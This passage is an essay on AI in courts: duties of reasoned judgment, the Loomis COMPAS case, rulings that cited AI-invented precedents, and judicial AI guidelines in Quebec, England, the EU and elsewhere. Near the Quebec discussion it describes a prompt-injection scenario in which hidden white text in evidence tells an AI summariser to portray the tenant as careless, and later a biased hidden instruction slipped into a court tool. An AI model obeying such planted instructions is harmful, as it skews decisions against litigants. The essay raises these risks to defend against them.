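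Litigants are owed reasons because they can influence the decision only by proof and argument. If the court makes no attempt to decide rationally, the proceeding becomes a farce. By contrast, two farmers who trade potatoes for onions need no defence of the trade beyond the fact that it suited them both.

On this account, an official needs more than impartiality and skill. Fuller's example is the judge at a livestock fair, who may have both but isn't required by her office to hear the farmers' arguments. A program that read the deposit file and awarded the correct sum without letting the tenant and landlord argue would fall short for the same reason. Fuller's account doesn't clearly exclude a program that received and answered both sides' arguments, so anyone who wants to exclude all machines needs a further argument.

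### A hearing after the summary

Fuller tests whether a task suits adjudication by asking whether the parties' proofs and arguments would still be meaningful. The same test works for a summarising tool. Suppose a landlord relies on an inventory that mentions no carpet stain. The tenant replies that his agent wrote it two weeks before she moved in, when furniture covered that part of the carpet. The tool reports that the inventory shows no stain and that the tenant disputes its accuracy. Both statements are true, but the summary leaves out her argument, which was all she could contribute.

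If an AI summary leaves out one of a party's points, the party can repeat it to the judge at an oral hearing. In a case decided on paper, the party has no such chance and may not even know that a summary exists. The court could send the summary to both sides and give them a few days to correct it before the judge reads it. Each party knows which of its own points should be there, so it can catch omissions that are hard for a judge to notice.

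This delays the case and gives a tenant without a lawyer another document to check, while the landlord's lawyer may use the opportunity to push for wording that favours the landlord. The judge therefore shouldn't treat a party's silence as agreement, and the original file must remain easy to consult.

A recommendation raises a different problem. If only the judge has seen the program's proposal of $450, the tenant has to argue against a figure she doesn't know about. Judges often form a provisional view before a hearing, and a tentative ruling, like those California judges issue, can make the hearing more useful by showing the parties what they have to answer. Showing the tenant the proposal would also help her respond, though the figure would still anchor the judge.

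### Reasons for the person who lost

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment. Two American arbitrations show how little reasoning some decision-makers provide. Judicature's *But Is It Reasoned* describes an award whose only discussion of the winning claims was that the claimants had proved each "by the greater weight of the evidence". In *Stage Stores, Inc. v. Jon Gunnerson* (2015), the parties had agreed to a "reasoned award", but the arbitrator gave no reasoning on one side's third contention. The Court of Appeals for the First District of Texas held that it couldn't determine whether the award was reasoned and that the matter could go back to the arbitrator for completion.

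That case concerned the wording of a contract, but it suggests a good standard for judgments: the reasons should answer what the loser argued. An LLM can turn a two-sentence award into six fluent pages in seconds, so length is no longer much evidence that anybody thought about the case. A court could use the same technology to list each party's arguments beside the paragraphs that answer them. If the tenant's point about the furniture has no paragraph beside it, the judge still has to address it.

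Explaining how software produced an output differs from justifying a ruling. Suppose the judge adopts the program's figure of $450, and the tenant asks why she has to pay it. A common technique called LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes and builds a simple model of the pattern. It might show that the carpet's age affected the figure most, followed by the tenant's postcode. That would explain the output, but it wouldn't give her a reason to pay. A justification would be that the landlord may recover what the carpet was still worth, and that half of its useful life remained.

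A completely accurate explanation may reveal a calculation that nobody could defend, and a ruling may have a sound justification even though its figure came partly from a postcode. The tenant needs the justification to decide whether to accept the ruling, and the explanation to find out that the postcode was used.

Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, which describe how a system usually works, from specific ones, which address a single output. ADELE, a pilot system that analyses case law and can predict outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only general explanations. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses an LLM to sort cases by whether they have a legal basis and gives reasons for each classification. Those reasons look more useful to a litigant, but they may be plausible without reflecting how the system reached its output. One opaque model can also yield several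 plausible explanations that contradict one another, which researchers call the "Rashomon effect". A tenant who receives only one of these explanations could spend her appeal contesting a factor that hardly affected the output.

### What a challenge is for

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation that they could use to challenge a decision. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the right in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers only fully automated decisions, so it would apply to a robot judge but not to a judge who consults a program. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made with a system's help. It entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, and a judge may sincerely say that she based hers on something else.

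Neither law states why litigants should be able to challenge a system, and the reason affects how much a court should spend on explanations. One possible purpose is to correct errors. The appeals judge Richard Posner argued in 1973 that legal procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. Suppose a court uses a tool in 10,000 deposit claims a year, an explanation costs $15 a claim, and each wrong ruling costs society $900. The explanations cost $150,000 a year. If they help parties to correct 200 wrong rulings, they save $180,000 and are worth the expense. If they help to correct only 100, they save $90,000, and by Posner's test the court should abolish them.

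The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would object on behalf of the 100 tenants who would then lose unjustly. He held that a person is entitled to win when the law is on her side, even if her winning leaves society as a whole worse off. Other theorists value the challenge itself, because a court that allows one treats the litigant as someone who can reason about her own case. They would think it wrong to deny her a challenge even if the ruling was correct.

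Explanations may be more valuable than they first appear, because a widely used tool can repeat one error in many cases. If one tenant discovers that the program misreads the dates on inventories, her challenge could lead to the correction of hundreds of other rulings. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour an approach based on whether litigants can use the right to an explanation in practice. A list of model parameters would be useless to a tenant without a lawyer, even if it might satisfy an expert witness.

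Some challenges are too broad for one case to settle. Fuller called a problem "polycentric" when, as in a spider's web, a pull on one strand shifts the tension in all the others. In one of his examples, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing that is just like all its other crossings. Building underpasses along the whole line might kill more people, for example in blasting accidents, than it saved, but one injured person's suit can't bring that question before the court. In the tenant's case, the judge can decide whether her carpet was cheap and had worn out after four years. But if she argues that the tool should stop assuming a ten-year life for every carpet, the answer affects landlords and tenants who aren't parties to the case. Fuller thought that management or agreement suited such problems better than adjudication, so the court needs somewhere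 else to send complaints about the tool's design, though the tenant should still be able to dispute the tool's effect on her own $900.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis tried to challenge a tool without being able to see how it worked. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other charges into account.

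The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool mentioned in the first section. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and didn't disclose how it weighed the facts about a defendant.

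Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't test its accuracy, it was based on group data, and it took his gender into account. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the vote was 7–0, with two concurring opinions, and that the tool's developer says he didn't design it for sentencing.

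On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court held that a defendant was denied due process because his death sentence rested partly on information he had no chance to answer. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. Loomis could check its 21 questions and answers, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

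This gave him only part of what he needed. Suppose COMPAS used the simple formula from the first section, in which each feature *x* has a weight *w*. Loomis could check every *x* but no *w*. If each of 12 arrests has a weight of 0.05 and everything else adds up to −1, then *z* = −1 + 12 × 0.05 = −0.4, and the estimated chance of reoffending is about 40%. If each arrest has a weight of 0.2, *z* is 1.4 and the chance is about 80%. The same true answers can produce either figure, and a defendant who can't see the weights can't argue that the formula gives old arrests too much weight.

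Bradley accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has done badly on supervision can get a medium or high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. But she thought that considering the score along with everything else gives a judge more information for individualising a sentence. She also said that judges should use their discretion when assessing a score, and noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases.

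Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, nobody in the courtroom could settle how it used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. Bradley held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on gender.

The court did restrict later use of COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings. The right-hand column is an assessment of what each warning leaves open.

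| Warning to the judge | What the defendant still can't establish |
|---|---|
| The developer has kept the weights and the scoring method secret | Whether the weights are reasonable |
| The scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals | Whether he is typical of his group |
| Some studies ask whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk | Whether this affected his own score |
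| The tool uses a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin | How often it is right about people in Wisconsin |
| The developer made it for the corrections department, not for sentencing | How much weight, if any, it deserves at sentencing |

The warnings are meant for a judge who might trust the score too much. Loomis had objected that he couldn't challenge the score, and the first warning only repeats this objection to the judge. A judge who takes all five warnings seriously knows that she should discount the score, but not by how much. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights, and this criticism seems justified as it applies to the right to challenge the evidence.

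The best defence of the ruling is that the alternative to a secret formula was often intuition, which a defendant can't inspect either. Bradley points out that courts and corrections officers had long relied on intuition for questions about treatment and supervision. But Wisconsin could also have used an open formula. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a concurring opinion, cites a study in which a model with only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. If that result holds for Wisconsin, the state gained no accuracy by using a secret formula.

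At the original hearing, the sentencing judge named COMPAS among his reasons for refusing probation. He later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the supreme court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The judge's assurance may be true, but a judge can't check what sentence he would have given without seeing the score, and any judge can offer the same assurance afterwards.

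Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in her concurrence, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is hard to apply, because a factor that a judge weighs will sometimes tip a close case. The official in the Dane County bail hearing who found the decision close and went along with the risk assessment arguably considered the assessment and relied on it. The distinction would not have satisfied Loomis's lawyer either, because Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, objected to the "use and consideration" of the score.

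Abrahamson was more open about what the court didn't know. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would give an appeal court something to review, although judges can say little about a tool's strengths without seeing its formula.

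Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case in October 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Court declined in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but that doesn't mean it endorsed the ruling below. Courts that buy tools now can avoid the problem by negotiating disclosure before they sign, though Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that developers may charge more or abandon the deal.

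### A right to a human judge

Loomis had a human judge, but that did not help him test the score. Some lawyers still argue that litigants have a right to a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal. It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, perhaps because its drafters in 1950 had no reason to imagine anything else.

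In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley fills this gap with the principle of human dignity, arguing that courts should read Article 6 in light of it. Dignity includes protection from dehumanisation, which a litigant before a machine risks because there may be nobody to hear her and she receives neither human judgement nor empathy. Lefley concludes that this reading strongly suggests human judges should stay at the core of the process.

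Under this argument, a hearing has value regardless of its result. But human courts can dehumanise people too, for example by deciding an eviction case in three minutes, and Article 6 also protects people from long delays. The phrase "at the core" also doesn't specify how much of the work judges must do themselves.

The American law professor Aziz Huq had already rejected a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered several possible grounds, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and found that none supports one. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which he thought would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better.

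Loomis would have gained more from Huq's right than from Lefley's, because he could have demanded evidence, which the state didn't have, that the scores were accurate for people in Wisconsin. Calibration is harder to apply to the carpet dispute. A court can follow 100 people with the same risk score and count how many reoffend, but no later event will show whether a stain was fair wear and tear. The tenant has to rely on a hearing and on reasons she can contest, so it matters more who hears her case.

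### What people think is fair

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on how the public sees algorithmic judges, with 1,822 participants, and a meta-analysis of the team's own data covering 3,039. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, so people would probably object more to a machine that sentenced the grieving bookkeeper than to one that applied the 30-day deadline.

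In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people regarded human judges as fairer than AI judges. A hearing before the AI judge and a decision that people could interpret both reduced the gap, and the researchers think that together they might even eliminate it. An AI judge that offers both might then seem as fair as a human judge who offers neither, but a human judge who also offered both could still seem fairer.

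If a cheap automated procedure makes tenants less willing to sue, some will lose their deposits without getting a ruling. The experiments suggest that people dislike machine judges partly because there is no hearing and no clear reasons are given, and a court can address both problems.

These studies can't show which procedure is fair. The participants were judging descriptions of cases and had no money or liberty at stake. Their distrust of the machines may partly reflect unfamiliarity, so it could fade even if the machines don't improve. Most people may also care little about fairness to a defendant they dislike, even though that defendant has the same right to a hearing as anyone else.

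A more serious difficulty is that a court could raise its fairness ratings without treating anybody better. Suppose a program lets a tenant speak for ten minutes, thanks her by name and then decides from the data it already had. She may call the process fair, although her hearing was meaningless by Fuller's standard. An experiment could test for this by giving half the participants the real reasons for a decision and the other half equally fluent reasons that had nothing to do with it. If both groups rated the decision equally fair, their ratings would reflect how well the reasons were written, not whether they were the real ones.

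## Who answers for the decision, and the limits courts have set

A tenant who wants to contest a ruling needs someone accountable for it. Court rules on AI nearly always make the judge who signs the ruling responsible, but they are much less clear about how well she must know the case, or even the text of the ruling, before signing.

### Responsibility, authorship and control

A person is responsible for a ruling if she has to explain it, correct it when it is wrong and accept the consequences. She is its author if she wrote its text and reasons. She controls it if she knows enough about the case to notice a mistake and is free to change the result.

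A judge can have any of these without the others. In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him as taking "full personal responsibility" for it and explaining that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version. He therefore controlled the passage without writing it. A judge might instead write every word of the carpet judgment herself after reading a summary that omits the agent's message about the mark in the bedroom. She is the author and answers for the ruling, but she does not control its most important finding of fact. If she signs the last of forty drafts at six in the evening without opening the file, she is responsible for a ruling she neither wrote nor controlled.

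A court can make a judge responsible for a decision just by writing a rule, but giving her control over it costs money because she needs time, training and a searchable file.

A judge's responsibility for a ruling also gives the parties limited protection. In most legal systems, litigants cannot sue a judge over a mistaken ruling, and a government cannot easily dismiss a judge for one. These rules keep judges independent, but they leave an appeal as the usual remedy. If a tenant loses $900 because the judge relied on an invented precedent, she does not recover the money until an appeal court agrees with her, even if the judge accepts full responsibility.

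Naming the judge as the responsible person can also shield others from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. Suppose a court's administrators buy a drafting tool, assign each judge forty files a day and tell the judges to check everything. If a judge misses a case that the tool invented, the public will blame the judge, even though the administrators chose the tool and set the workload.

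### Rulings that nobody checked

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material in the summer of 2025. One of them, Neals (2025), wrote to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in a securities case. His chambers banned this, but only verbally. An early draft went onto the docket, the court's public record, on 30 June without the usual review. It contained case quotations that didn't exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, and defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July.

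Wingate (2025) gave a similar account. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and an early draft of an order went onto the docket on 20 July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* explains that the order paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. The defendants asked for a correction, and a new order replaced the draft three days later.

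Neals called the release "human error", and Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge explained in his letter who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the final rulings. If those include the withdrawn texts, each judge signed something he had either not read or not checked.

Both judges also removed the faulty text from public view so that nobody would cite it. That aim is reasonable, but a warning across the first page would also have served it and let the public see what went wrong. Neals's final opinion has a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote, as he quotes it, doesn't mention AI. He explained more fully nearly four months after the faulty opinion, in reply to questions from Senator Charles Grassley.

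Neals's remedy was to put his ban in writing, which will help only if staff obey it. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attach a printed copy of each case it cites. This gives him some control even if a clerk secretly uses AI, because an invented case cannot be printed from a legal database. The check would not reveal a missing fact. Both judges mention that their citation-checking software contains AI, so even a chambers that bans generative AI may depend on some form of AI.

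The facts of the Canadian case are less certain. In March 2026, La Presse reported that a ruling by Quebec's Superior Court cited precedents that do not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes it as a commercial fraud case that ended in a judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants are appealing and allege that the ruling includes fake case law from the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge or the judge's staff used AI, but the parties' complaint would be much the same if a person had made up the cases.

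In California, lawyers cited fake precedents that ended up in a court order. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the appeal court's opinion in *Campos & Munoz*, a dispute between a former couple over custody of a dog. Leslie Ann Munoz and her lawyer relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent case that came from a blogger's article on Reddit. The lawyer also cited a version of *Marriage of Teegarden* that matched no real case and that AI had apparently generated. After a hearing in September 2024, a court commissioner acting as a judge refused Joan Pablo Torres Campos custody of the dog and told his lawyer to write the order. She included both fake cases, even though the order went against her own client, and the commissioner signed it. The hearing has no transcript, so the appeal court could not tell what the commissioner had said there about the cases.

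In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies on fake cases for a material part of a decision, but it upheld the order because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected. It also fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 for citing the fake cases on appeal, where she had insisted that *Twigg* was genuine even after the other side called it invented.

| Ruling | Source of the false material | Who raised it | What happened |
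|---|---|---|---|
| Securities case, New Jersey | An intern's research with ChatGPT | Defence lawyers | The judge withdrew the opinion and issued another |
| School diversity case, Mississippi | A clerk's draft with Perplexity | The defendants | A corrected order replaced it after three days |
| Fraud case, Quebec | Unknown | The defendants | They are appealing |
| *Campos & Munoz*, California | The other side's filings | Torres's side, after he had appealed | The appeal court upheld the order |

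In every case a party, not the court, raised the problem. These parties had lawyers who could look up a citation, but the tenant in the deposit claim might accept an invented precedent as real. National Magazine notes that fake citations never enter the statistics if the judge, the lawyers and the parties all miss them.

### What should happen to a ruling with invented law

The California judges cite *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), in which a Georgia appeal court reversed an order because the fake cases it cited made meaningful review impossible. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on invented authorities. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the arbitrator's use of AI was not in itself the ground for annulment. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, traces the ruling to the maxim "he who decides must hear", which entitles parties who choose an arbitrator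 to have that person make the decision.

In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon, a managing attorney at a California appeal court, argues that the state should reverse every decision that rests on fabricated authority, without asking whether the error changed the result. He says an appeal court cannot assess a judge's reasoning if the law it starts from does not exist.

The best argument against automatic reversal is that a party could notice a fake case, say nothing and raise it only if he loses. The rule that defeated Torres, which requires a party to object in time, exists partly to prevent this. The rule works when both sides have lawyers, but it is hard on a party without one. Objecting doesn't always work either. *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (Volokh, 2026) describes a hearing about a protective order for a child in which the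 opposing lawyer promptly told the judge about the errors, but the judge relied on the fictitious case anyway. A fair compromise would excuse a party without a lawyer for failing to object and hold a represented party to the ordinary rule.

*Campos* also exposed a gap in California's standards. Under a standard that has applied since September 2025, judges there who use generative AI in deciding cases should take reasonable steps to verify its output. Eight days after issuing its opinion, the appeal court added a note that this standard appears to cover only AI used by judges and their staff. A judge who does not use AI can still sign a lawyer's draft that cites invented cases. In *Don't sign blind*, Barmann (2026), a supervising judge in California, concludes that judges now share with lawyers the duty to verify the law they rely on.

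### Quebec's list of tasks

The heads of Quebec's courts signed common guidelines on 31 August 2026. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the La Presse story had added to the sense of urgency. In Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the chief judges mostly draw the line by task. They advise against using generative AI for:

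- substantive legal reasoning
- analysing facts or weighing evidence and credibility
- determining the outcome
- drafting any part of the reasons
- finding outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not had a chance to debate

The last item would cover the judge who privately asks a chatbot how long carpets last.

Judges may consider using AI for lesser tasks under strict conditions. These tasks include correcting the language of texts they have already written (but not draft judgments), building a chronology from facts they have already identified, and summarising testimony in purely descriptive terms. Judges must check the output against the source and cannot blame the tool for any error.

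It is unclear how binding the document is. The chief judges call all of it recommendations and list tasks as "not recommended", but they also write that AI "must not be used" if its purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. In their press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026), they add that generative AI cannot do the work of judging "even in part". They name no penalty for a judge who ignores the recommendations. This may be deliberate, because stronger control over individual judges would raise questions about their independence.

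### England's principles and pilots

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October. The statement is mainly for senior judges and the officials who work with them on adopting AI. Its separate *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises individual judges and their staff.

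According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. This covers much of what Quebec's judges prohibit, but states it as a principle. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no access to the web. Pilots have tested AI for summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and examined how much human checking each task needs.

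The English and Quebec approaches overlap in part. The English guidance also sorts tasks to some extent. *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the guidance accepts AI for summarising large bodies of text but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. Quebec has also run a pilot. The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteers, about 11% of that court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026. The main practical difference is that English judges have approved tools, while the Quebec guidelines assume that judges have none.

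### One summary under both sets of rules

A summary of the evidence is the hardest case for both approaches, because it looks like clerical work but can settle a dispute about facts. Suppose the judge in the carpet case wants an AI tool to condense the 140 text messages between the tenant and the agent. The table shows what the rules seem to imply for the message about the mark.

| What the summary does | Quebec | England and Wales |
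|---|---|---|
| Reports that the agent apologised in the first week for a mark in the bedroom | Acceptable as description, if the judge checks the message itself | Acceptable from an approved tool, if the judge verifies it |
| Adds that the stain was therefore probably there already | Not acceptable, because it interprets a disputed fact | Doubtful, because assessing the evidence is the judge's job |
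| Leaves the message out | Not acceptable if the tool judged it irrelevant, though the summary won't show this | The judge has to discover the omission when she verifies |

Quebec's chief judges anticipated part of this problem. They distinguish descriptive selection, which reproduces what someone said, when and in what order, from normative selection, which decides what is relevant or credible. They allow AI to help only with descriptive selection. But cutting 140 messages to ten requires deciding which ten matter. A tool can avoid making that decision if it gives every message its own line, or if the judge picks the ten messages and the tool condenses them. An ordinary summary involves normative selection because the tool chooses what to include.

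England's duty to verify has a different weakness. Suppose the file takes 50 minutes to read, the summary takes 5, and checking each line of the summary against its source takes 15. The judge saves 30 minutes and will probably catch any false statement. But she can find the missing message only by reading the file, and then the summary saves her no time. The Quebec judges concede in their guidelines that checking may cancel the apparent gain in efficiency. For English judges to save time, somebody has to define how much checking is enough, for example by having the judge search the full file for every fact the parties dispute.

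Quebec's data rules make the summary even harder. Judges there should not give a tool confidential or identifiable information, or notes on a current case. In an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, the chief judges admit that almost all material from a case under deliberation falls within the protected categories. The judge would have to remove every name and address from the messages before she could use the permission to summarise them.

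They also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions. A landlord could use white text on a white page to instruct any AI processing the file to describe the tenant as careless. A person would not see the text, but the software might follow it. England's ban on web access doesn't remove this risk, because the instruction is in the evidence itself.

The English approach already covers more ambitious uses in immigration cases. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges there have trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. The tool can summarise bundles of evidence, list the issues in dispute and put that list into a template for the decision. Judges may not use it for analysis, but identifying the issues in dispute is often the first step of the analysis, and Quebec's rule against interpreting the relevance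 of facts would probably exclude using AI for that step. The judges can also ask the tool whether their decision has dealt with everything in the evidence and submissions. That seems a better use, because the judge has already done her reasoning and can check a false alarm in a few minutes.

Quebec's list is easier to enforce because a logged request to assess a witness's credibility proves a breach, whereas it is hard to prove that a judge approved a summary without checking it. But prohibitions do not stop judges from wanting help. The Superior Court of Québec acknowledges in its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) that several of its judges were already using AI tools personally, without oversight. The tenant's messages would be safer in a secure tool that the court can monitor than in a judge's private account.

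The English approach depends on evidence from pilots, and independent evidence is scarce. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) maps 45 tools in use or in development across civil justice in England and Wales, including in advice services and private providers as well as courts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* summarises the related report, which finds that AI is spreading faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public. Outsiders have little reason to trust the safeguards when a court tests a tool on its own judges and does not publish the detailed results.

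### Legislation and other guidelines

The European Union has the most detailed law, but its main rules for courts do not apply yet. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, exempt purely ancillary administrative work such as removing names from judgments. The statement that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity" is also in the recitals, so it guides interpretation but does not create a separate legal duty.

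A tool that summarises evidence helps a judge interpret facts, so it seems to fall in the high-risk class. However, the Act excludes some listed tools that pose no significant risk, including those that perform only a preparatory task, and a supplier could argue that summarising is preparatory. The exclusion should not apply where a summary materially influences the outcome, as one that left out the agent's apology would. It never applies to a tool that profiles people, as most risk-scoring tools do.

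Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act mentions automation bias, but it requires only that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of it. Courts that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in court, The National Law Review reported.

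Since February 2025, the Act has banned tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It is unclear whether the ban covers the scores judges see at sentencing, since these usually also count earlier convictions.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a Cartagena judge in a case about an autistic child's medical costs. The judge had put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his ruling. The court found no violation of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the tool. Like Birss, he already had his own answer to compare with the tool's. The court held that AI may not replace human reasoning in a judgment, set criteria such as transparency and verification, and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which it did in December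 2024.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court adopted an opinion on AI with safeguards that look just as strong. It bars AI from replacing a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is only for reference, judges remain responsible, and users may stop relying on a tool at any time. But the opinion also encourages courts to develop warnings for rulings that deviate from the norm. Where a judge has to justify such a deviation to her superiors, as Luo describes, she is still fully responsible for the judgment, but they share control over it without signing it.

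| Rule | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk judicial tools | Law, but applies only from 2 December 2027 |
| Colombia, T-323 and the council's guidelines | In force since 2024 |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion | In force since December 2022 |
| California, standard on judges' use of generative AI | In effect since 1 September 2025 |
| Quebec, common guidelines | Recommendations since 31 August 2026 |
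| England and Wales, position statement | Judicial policy since 9 October 2026, not legislation |
| UNESCO, guidelines for courts and tribunals | Published in December 2025, not binding |

UNESCO's guidelines offer principles such as human oversight and auditability to courts that have no rules of their own. Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* reports that the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice issued a framework in the same month. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* reports that India's Gujarat High Court prohibits AI for drafting orders and for sentencing but permits it for research and "support in drafting". A judge there could reasonably be unsure when permitted support becomes prohibited drafting.

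American federal judges had only interim guidance when Neals wrote his letter. The courts' administrative office had issued it in July 2025 to permit experiments with AI while a task force worked on something more permanent.

### Who chooses, tunes and withdraws the tool

A judge may check every draft carefully and still depend on the software's supplier. Judicial independence normally means that no government, litigant or superior can tell a judge how to decide a case. A supplier can influence her decision without giving an order, by changing what she sees before she decides.

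The British government is a party to every asylum appeal, since it is defending its own refusal. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs the tribunal's administration and says that its AI tool follows the ministry's principles for responsible AI. Nothing suggests that officials have adjusted the tool against the people appealing. But judges should be able to check this for themselves, as they would if one side's lawyers had supplied the summary.

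Developers usually give an LLM standing instructions that the judge never sees, and a small change to them can have a large effect. Somebody could add a line telling it to begin every summary with inconsistencies in the appellant's story. No law would have changed, and each summary might still be accurate. Eastern Eye puts the backlog at 104,400 asylum appeals. If the new line changed the result in only one appeal in a hundred, it would affect 1,044 people. A single prejudiced judge could not affect nearly as many, and her name would be on her rulings.

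Courts therefore need control of the standing instructions, as well as the right to read them. According to Legal Cheek, a steering group under England's lead AI judge is the "sole route" for overseeing the development, piloting and deployment of tools. This protects courts by placing a judge between the ministry and the courtroom, but it also concentrates influence in a few senior judges. Birss, the current lead, becomes Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November 2026. A junior judge who thinks an approved tool is skewed would have to complain to a group led by someone far senior to her. The group should also accept complaints from parties and their lawyers, and publish its answers.

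A private supplier has less interest in who wins an asylum appeal, but it may want to make its product look fast or to keep its methods secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Many legal products are "wrappers", programs built on another company's LLM. Deccan Herald points out that this makes it harder for a court to audit the data and training behind them. Learned Hand's tool in Los Angeles combines models from three companies, so a change by any one of them could alter the drafts without the court having chosen it. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of each update and keep the old version running until the court has tested the new one on closed cases. The court should also record which version produced each output, or a party who discovers a fault later will not know whether it affected her case.

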